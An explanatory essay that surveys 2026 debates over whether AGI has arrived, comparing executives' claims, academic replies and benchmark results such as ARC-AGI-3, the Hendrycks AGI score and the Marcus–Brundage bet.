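In a comment on the Daily Nous article, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argued against inferring intelligence from behaviour. He said that a big enough look-up table, with a stored reply for everything a judge might type, could pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. The usual objection is that such a table is impossible, because covering every 1,000-character message written with a set of 30 characters would take 30¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷, and the visible universe has only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepted this but said his point was conceptual. He argued that if something unintelligent can give good answers, we should also consider how a system produces them, and that we know a computer does this differently from a person.

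He seems right that we should use all the evidence. But he also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe, which assumes, without showing, that language models are unintelligent. A language model is far too small to store all its answers, so it has to work most of them out somehow, and the question is whether that counts as intelligence.

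Another commenter, Daniel Story, pointed out that the four define AGI by what humans can do, but call it "anthropocentric bias" when critics demand human abilities that involve a body. They could fix this inconsistency by limiting the definition to tasks a person can do at a desk, but their AGI would then be narrower than the word "general" implies.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and his colleagues of redefining AGI. They argue that the term has historically meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, and that high test scores are poor evidence of this because companies train their models for the tests. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded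 that the pigeons could reason abstractly.

Their best evidence is a comparison of how people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers even when the material was explicitly uncertain. This would be a dangerous habit in a founder. But it is still a difference in behaviour, so it shows that a test has to record confidence as well as the final answer, not that behaviour is the wrong thing to look at.

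Two of their other points are weaker. They cited an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. A gain that small could be because companies are slow to change, as Ravi Kumar, head of the IT company Cognizant, said at Davos of most businesses. They also played down AI's solutions to open mathematical problems, partly because some of those problems were obscure. That argument is much weaker now that AI has solved some very famous ones.

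In April, *Nature* published another reply. Alfredo Vannacci's *AI and the human mind* (2026) objects to treating people and language models as two equally mysterious black boxes. Vannacci argues that engineers built the models and know they work by predicting tokens, so there is no need to invoke intelligence to explain what they do. He thinks that establishing AGI would require showing that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

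It's hard to see how any machine could pass Vannacci's test, because everything a computer does follows from its mechanism. The same may well be true of a brain, and people wouldn't stop being intelligent if neuroscientists explained the brain completely. Vannacci could answer that the concept of intelligence comes from humans, but then his test would apply only to machines, which is the unequal treatment that Chen and his colleagues complain about. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also doesn't explain why it gets a particular proof right. Bergen told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

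Some reactions were favorable. The philosopher Martin Peterson called the comment "pretty good and convincing". Others had reached the same view independently, including the writer Robin Sloan, who declared in January that AGI was here because "generality has been achieved" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Sloan pointed out that earlier systems such as AlphaGo each had one purpose, whereas language models turned out to do many different things. This is true, but it concerns how many kinds of task a model can attempt, not how well it does them.

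*AGI is Here*, a forum post from February, lists abilities that its author, in 2018, would have expected AGI to have, such as reasoning, planning and achieving goals, and concludes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 qualify. Using an old standard is a sensible way to avoid moving the goalposts, but the author wrote the list in 2026 and introduces it with "I'd probably have said", so it is weaker evidence than a list written in 2018 would be.

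### What other company leaders were saying

Most of the statements that journalists compared with Huang's came before the interview, so they were about AGI and not about him. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke about a week after the interview, but Buntz, not Brockman, connected his remarks with Huang's.

| Who | When | How close | What they meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2026 | Five to ten years | Every human cognitive ability, at its best |
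| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years | Avoids the word AGI |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | February 2026 | "Pretty close at this point" | Not stated |
| Elon Musk, Tesla and xAI | 9 March 2026 | By the end of 2026 | Not stated |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | 23 March 2026 | Achieved | A company worth over $1 billion, however briefly |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Around 1 April 2026 | "70 to 80% there" | Almost any intellectual task done on a computer |

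Brockman's figure claimed less for these models than Huang did, even though Brockman is president of OpenAI, which makes some of the models that claws run on. He also expected AGI to still be "jagged", or uneven, when it came, so he wasn't requiring it to be perfect.

Altman's position is the hardest to establish, and his use of the term seems even less consistent than Huang's. In December 2025 he said on a podcast that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world much, and proposed defining superintelligence instead, Windows Central reports. Early in 2026 he told Forbes, "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it," and a few days later explained that he meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", according to Gizmodo. He then said AGI still needed "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", according to Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. In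 late February, Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026) reported that he considered AGI close.

Altman also predicted in February that AI would soon do a chief executive's work better than "certainly me" (Angelo, 2026, *Sam Altman says not even the CEO’s job is safe from AI*), which is very close to what Fridman asked about. Altman was describing future rather than existing AI, but his prediction sets a higher bar than Huang's app, because OpenAI is a large company that has to survive.

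Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, contradicted Altman in the same Forbes article, saying he didn't think AI was "anywhere close" to AGI and that reaching it was "not about Sam or me declaring it". Nadella had a reason to say so, since Microsoft's contract with OpenAI still depended on AGI at the time. But his objection applies equally to Huang, who declared AGI about seven weeks later.

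Musk's date deserves the least weight. Observatory Agent Phenomenology's *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026), citing the news site Electrek, reports that in 2024 he predicted AGI for 2025. He also said Tesla would be one of the first companies to make it.

Hassabis changed his tone the most. By August he was talking about "standing in the foothills of the singularity", a point at which machines begin to speed up their own progress, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). His earlier "nowhere near" is therefore good evidence of what a leading sceptic thought two months before Huang's claim, but not of what he thinks now.

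### Giving up the word

Some executives had stopped using the term AGI before Huang said it had arrived. Dario Amodei has "always disliked" it, Gizmodo reports. He usually says "powerful AI", which he thought could arrive by 2027 (Fortune, 2025), or a "country of geniuses in a data center" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, called AGI "a funny term" in January because AI had already passed it by some definitions. Her main example was coding (Tech Newsday, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman rejected "narratives about a race to AGI" when he announced Microsoft's work on "humanist superintelligence" (Fortune, 2025).

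Replacing the term AGI is convenient for companies that have promised it and not delivered it, and Gizmodo doubts that they have simply found more ambitious goals. The substitutes aren't much clearer. Nobody has said how to count the "geniuses in a data centre", and Huang later called a self-driving car superintelligent.

Researchers have better reasons to drop the term "AGI". Kahn reports that some computer scientists avoid it because nobody can define or measure it. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the idea itself is mistaken. "There’s no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she said in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. She argues that abilities can work against each other. For example, young children learn fast because their minds change easily, which also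 makes them poor long-term planners. Chen and his colleagues mention the view that general intelligence doesn't exist but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting at Daily Nous, thought this was the important step in their argument.

Gopnik may be right that no mind is good at everything, but people who run companies already use a rough idea of general ability. They know some employees can take on almost any new job and others can't, and they want to know which kind an AI resembles.

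Marcus made a more practical objection in October 2025, when he told his audience that AGI "might not even be the right goal", at least for now. His example was AlphaFold 3, a DeepMind system that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. Biologists use it every day, even though it can't write a sonnet. Hector similarly points out that surgeons don't need to be good at gardening.

Others worry about how talk of AGI affects politics. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Science News that a focus on AGI's imminent arrival could distract people from the effects AI already has (*As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the supposed race makes AI's progress look inevitable and gives governments an excuse to do nothing. Huang's claim might even help the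 institute's case, because if a short-lived app is enough to count as AGI, reaching AGI is a poor reason for a national race.

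## Has AGI been achieved by researchers' definitions?

Some researchers would drop the word AGI, but others have tried to make it measurable. Their tests make it possible to check Huang's claim without relying on what a company is worth. By most of these tests, AI was well short of AGI in March 2026. It is less clear whether this was still true in December, because AI had improved a great deal and nobody had published a full set of results for the newest models.

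### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

A week before the Fridman interview came out, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposed comparing AI with ordinary adults, one mental ability at a time. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, and they include Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel.

They divide human thinking into ten "faculties". Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing how far to trust your own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic ones.

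To score an AI, testers would give it many tasks for each faculty, keeping the tasks private so that companies couldn't train on them. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, then work out what share of these people the AI beat for each faculty. If an AI beat 97% of them at reasoning and 20% at learning, the testers would report both figures rather than an average.

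Burnell and colleagues don't set an exact threshold for AGI, but they write that an AI that lags behind people in even one faculty "cannot match the generality of human intelligence". To reasonably count as AGI, a system would therefore need, at minimum, to score above the median adult in all ten faculties.

Few adults would meet this standard, which requires being above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, one adult in 1,024 (0.5¹⁰) would pass. The real share is higher because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about one adult in 11 would pass.

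No real AI has a published profile. The profiles in the DeepMind paper describe imaginary systems, because good tests didn't yet exist for several faculties. The day after the paper's date, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest to build such tests. The contest covered attention, metacognition, executive functions, social cognition and learning, according to *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* by zxsimon, who won a prize for a test of executive functions.

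Other researchers have tested parts of the list. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 language models with 36 people on metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. The best model scored 66.8, against 66.7 for engineers, 65.8 for PhD students and 62.7 for high-school students. Each group had only 12 people, so the best model effectively tied with the engineers. The median model scored 57.9, and most models were far behind people in metacognition and self-awareness. The study came out in September 2026 but tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so the best models available in March 2026 might have scored higher.

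AI models commonly seem to be poor at knowing when they might be wrong. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open-weight models on text versions of 13 psychology experiments. For most of the models, stated confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right than it is for people. When the models could bet on their own answers, most always placed the same bet, including some that answered accurately, whereas people normally bet more when they feel sure. Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, so this too is only indirect evidence about the most capable models.

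AI systems in March 2026 seem more likely to fail at learning than at any other faculty. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or within a single conversation, and they think an AI should be able to pick up new skills and keep them. A model that couldn't do this seems unlikely to beat half of all adults at learning, though nobody has run the test that would settle it.

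### A score of 57%

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), published five months before the interview, puts a single number on progress toward AGI. Under its definition, an AI must think at least as well as "a well-educated adult", and across at least as wide a range of subjects. The researchers exclude earnings from the definition, pointing out that the iPhone makes billions without being intelligent. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus.

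"A Definition of AGI" tests ten abilities, taken from a theory that psychologists developed over a century of testing people's intelligence. Each ability is worth 10 points, and an AI needs all 100 to count as AGI. Many of the tasks are easy for people, such as saying whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme, finding the way through a maze, or recalling a grocery list. People mark the answers by hand, so two markers may reach slightly different totals.

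| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | What GPT-5 could still gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
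| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 43 |

GPT-5 scored 29 out of 30 on knowledge, literacy and mathematics combined, and 28 out of 70 on everything else. Both GPT-5 and GPT-4 scored zero for storing new memories, although GPT-5's total score was double GPT-4's.

The total can rise without any change in memory. If a later model gained every point GPT-5 is missing outside memory, it would add 33 to GPT-5's 57 and reach 90%, but it could still be unable to tell you tomorrow what you told it today. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such an AI would have a kind of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total.

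Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, blames the equal weights. An AI that scores 90% for speed earns nine points, which offset most of the ten it loses by remembering nothing. But it isn't obvious what would work better. If an AI's overall score were its lowest score in any ability, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero, which would hide two years of progress. The ten separate scores are more useful than any single number.

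There is no official score for models from March 2026 or later. Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August, and the paper *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used the original table. The total must have gone up since then, but we can only guess by how much.

### Does a notebook count as memory?

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage when answering questions by itself. Huang, however, was talking about claws, which save notes to disk. A claw that had written down a grocery list could read it back the next day and would presumably get some of the points for memory storage.

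Hendrycks and colleagues are suspicious of this kind of help. They call it a "capability contortion" when a model uses one strength to cover for a missing ability, such as reading a huge amount of old text because it can't remember. They expect the method to fail on jobs that involve weeks of accumulated detail.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They acknowledge that nobody thinks a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator, and that a memory test doesn't measure memory if the AI can look up the answers online. To address this, they would give the human participants the same tools.

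That seems the better approach for judging Huang's claim, since an agent running a company would have its notes. It makes claws look better than the bare model, but how much better depends on what the notes have to replace. Notes work as well as memory for a shopping list, but written tips on haggling are a poor substitute for practice.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It therefore tests how well an AI handles new tasks. In March 2026 it released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games that come without instructions, as the blogger ddxgz explains.

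A player sees a simple screen and has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but nobody tells the player that the guards are dangerous or where the exit is. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help.

The foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public. For each level, it compares the number of actions an AI takes with the median among the people who completed that level. People who got stuck on a level don't affect its median, so the human score of 100% doesn't mean that everyone completed every level.

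AI systems scored poorly at first. Claude scored 0.25% at launch, Particle News reported. Two models released in the following weeks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. OpenClaw, the software in Huang's example, scored only 5.2% in May, with memory and the ability to run code, according to ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*. It played the public games, which developers can study in advance, so its score isn't directly comparable with the others.

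By early September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with those tools, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected such efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI.

Astra's two scores differ because OpenAI's tools preserve the model's earlier reasoning from one request to the next, while the standard set-up carries forward only the notes the model writes. Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's tools even at its lowest reasoning setting, but no higher than 62.7% in the standard set-up at any setting.

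Specialized software had already produced high scores on some games. A program built at Duke University raised Claude's score on one game from 0.25% to 97.1%, according to Particle News. In July, an agent called Tycho completed all the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Some of the intelligence behind these results may belong to the programmers, who could look at the games first. Astra's result is more convincing because OpenAI made its memory tools for general use and the games weren't public.

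Astra's best run cost $18,817. Even if it had covered all 135 games, that would be $139 a game, several times what the foundation paid its human players. AI had gone from failing the test completely in March to nearly solving it six months later, but ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and clear goals. It would also expect an AGI to solve the games in the standard set-up.

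### The Marcus–Brundage bet

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage list ten tasks and agree that AI systems able to do eight of them would be strong evidence of general intelligence. If AI systems can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if they can't, Brundage will give $20,000.

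A panel of judges will decide, so any verdict before they do is an estimate. The judges may allow some tailoring for each task, up to roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. This makes several items easier than they look. For example, a program could check every case cited in a legal brief against a database before anyone saw the brief.

| Task | Met by March 2026? | Met by December 2026? |
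|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including the jokes and the plot twist | Doubtful | Unclear |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Probably | Probably |
| Write engaging obituaries with no invented facts | Doubtful | Probably |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | No | Partly |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Probably | Probably |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Doubtful | Arguable |
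| Write Pulitzer-level books | No | No sign of it |
| Write Oscar-level screenplays | No | No sign of it |
| Make Nobel-level scientific discoveries | No | Arguable |
| Turn mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Doubtful | Very probably |

By these estimates, AI had completed two of the tasks by March. By December it had completed four, or eight if the judges counted every doubtful case as a success.

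The coding task is hard to judge because human programmers rarely write bug-free code at that length. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes a trial in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in the App Store. A person had to step in once, because the agent had forgotten where it kept some login details.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Claude found the proof with his guidance, and it consists of 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. An AI that can do this can very probably translate ordinary published proofs into checkable form, which is the last task on the list.

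Whether the proof is also a "Nobel-caliber" discovery is a matter of judgment. There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, and the task requires "little or no human involvement" and a change of paradigm. Alpöge steered the early work, though he said Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). OpenAI's AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture may be a better candidate. The conjecture concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) cites Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

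If AI fails at the books and screenplays, Brundage needs it to succeed at every other task, including the Nobel-level discovery. When the bet was new, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. He may still win, but that estimate now looks too high.

The list is also a strange test of ordinary human ability. By the two men's own count, ordinary adults could do four of the tasks, experts could do two more, and the remaining four are at the limit of what people can do. To reach eight, an AI has to do at least two of those last four. Almost nobody could do that, so an AI could fall short of the eight needed to win the bet and still be as intelligent as most people.

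### Why uneven abilities split opinion

Four days after the Riemann proof, Google DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 very easy questions. One example is counting the blocks on a table (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The exam repeats each question and makes small changes to it (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*), and a model has to be right every time. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, managed this 92.4% of the time. People also make mistakes on easy questions, but a careful adult would probably do better.

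Researchers call this kind of profile "jagged". We find it confusing because human abilities tend to go together. If a stranger told you she had proved the Riemann hypothesis, you could safely assume that she could count blocks. That doesn't hold for an AI, which gets good at whatever its training covered well. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern across several AI systems. Factual knowledge and language were among their strongest abilities, while planning and object permanence (knowing that a ball still exists after it rolls behind the sofa) were among the weakest.

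AI's uneven abilities also lead people to form very different opinions of it, depending on what they use it for. A mathematician may have seen it do the best work of the decade, while someone who asked it to organize a playlist may have spent three hours correcting it. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes AI as underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory, and it can be both because its abilities are uneven.

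People who agree about all these results can still disagree about whether AGI has been achieved. One group says that a general intelligence can't have serious gaps in its abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power. On this view, an AI that can't remember anything from one day to the next isn't AGI, even if it can prove many theorems.

The other group, which includes Chen and his colleagues writing in *Nature*, requires only breadth and depth comparable to a person's, because everyone has gaps. The strict tests would be hard for people too. Only a minority of adults would be above the median in all ten of DeepMind's faculties, and Hendrycks and colleagues admit that a full score means mastering every ability on their list, which is much more than a degree requires.

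The generous group is right that perfection is the wrong standard. But an AI's gaps are more serious than a person's, partly because some of those gaps affect almost everything the AI does. You can run a shop without being able to read a map, but it's very hard to run one if you forget your own rules, as Luna did in San Francisco.

A company can hire a bookkeeper who is bad with customers and a salesman who is bad at arithmetic, because each can do what the other can't. But agents running on the same model all have the same weaknesses, so adding more of them doesn't help. This may be a better explanation than Huang's of why 100,000 claws couldn't build Nvidia.

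### How can AI prove the Riemann hypothesis and not be AGI?

On 25 November, five days after the Riemann proof, Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He uses the term for an AI that can do the mental tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He uses "full AGI" for AI that can do the whole range of human thinking, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and has said it would follow three to six years after minimal AGI.

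Legg, who gave AGI its name, had earlier put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%, so he has become more confident. But if he thought it already existed, he would have given a figure close to 100%. He evidently believes that even this weakest form of AGI hadn't clearly arrived eight months after Huang's claim.

The Hendrycks score helps explain his estimate. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so even a result as extraordinary as proving the Riemann hypothesis would not raise its total. Minimal AGI depends on the abilities where AI is still weak.

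Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years, down from the five to ten he gave in January. He still requires AGI to have the full range of human abilities, and he has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which an AI that knows only what people knew in 1911 has to come up with general relativity. Einstein had to decide what was wrong with existing physics before he could fix it, whereas someone trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis already has the question and knows what an answer would look like. The test is reasonable for full AGI but much too hard for AGI in the usual loose sense, since Einstein is the only person known to have passed it.

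A more general reason AI is so far ahead in mathematics is that a computer can check each attempt at a proof, so a model can learn from a huge number of them. No program can determine whether a research question was worth asking. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between tasks with easily verified answers and open-ended tasks.

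Their evidence includes *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to tackle the main questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the scientists who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Those scientists may have preferred their own approach, two cases are very few, and newer models have come out since August. But the pattern matches METR's results and those of *CogGym* (2026), which compared 50 models with people in 258 experiments on common sense. The models were getting closer to human judgments, but much more slowly than they were improving at mathematics and coding.

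The gap between AI's strong and weak abilities can grow while both improve, so a growing gap doesn't contradict Legg or Hassabis. They expect the weak abilities to match an ordinary person's within a few years, which could happen even as AI gets further ahead in mathematics. Both men work for a company that sells AI, but that alone isn't a reason to dismiss their forecasts as hype. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that most people, including AI experts, had expected too little progress. The leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic.

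Koray Kavukcuoglu, another of Legg's colleagues, who leads the development of Google's Gemini models, says there will never be an AGI benchmark (Schock, 2026, *Deepmind*). He would look at whether people let AI products make decisions for them. That measures trust, and people can trust a machine too early, as some of Eliza's users did in the 1960s. Still, he is probably right that no single score will persuade everyone, because 99.9% didn't persuade the people who designed ARC-AGI-3.

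The verdicts below are judgments based on partial results, except where a definition comes with a clear score.

| Definition of AGI | March 2026 | December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median adult in all ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | Probably not | Unknown | A full set of test results, and evidence of lasting learning |
| A score of 100% on ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No | Probably not | A score for any model after GPT-5, and long-term memory |
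| Learning any human skill as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | No, with scores below 1% | Not shown, though its latest test is nearly solved | Tests with open-ended goals |
| Eight of ten hard tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | No, about two | Probably not, between four and eight | Prize-winning books and films, and a ruling from the judges |
| The mental tasks most people can do (Legg's minimal AGI) | Probably not | Not clearly | Reliability on easy tasks |
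| The full range of human thinking (Hassabis) | No | No | Continual learning and original theories |
| Breadth and depth comparable to a person's (Chen and colleagues) | Yes, they argue | Yes, with stronger evidence | Agreement that the remaining gaps don't matter |
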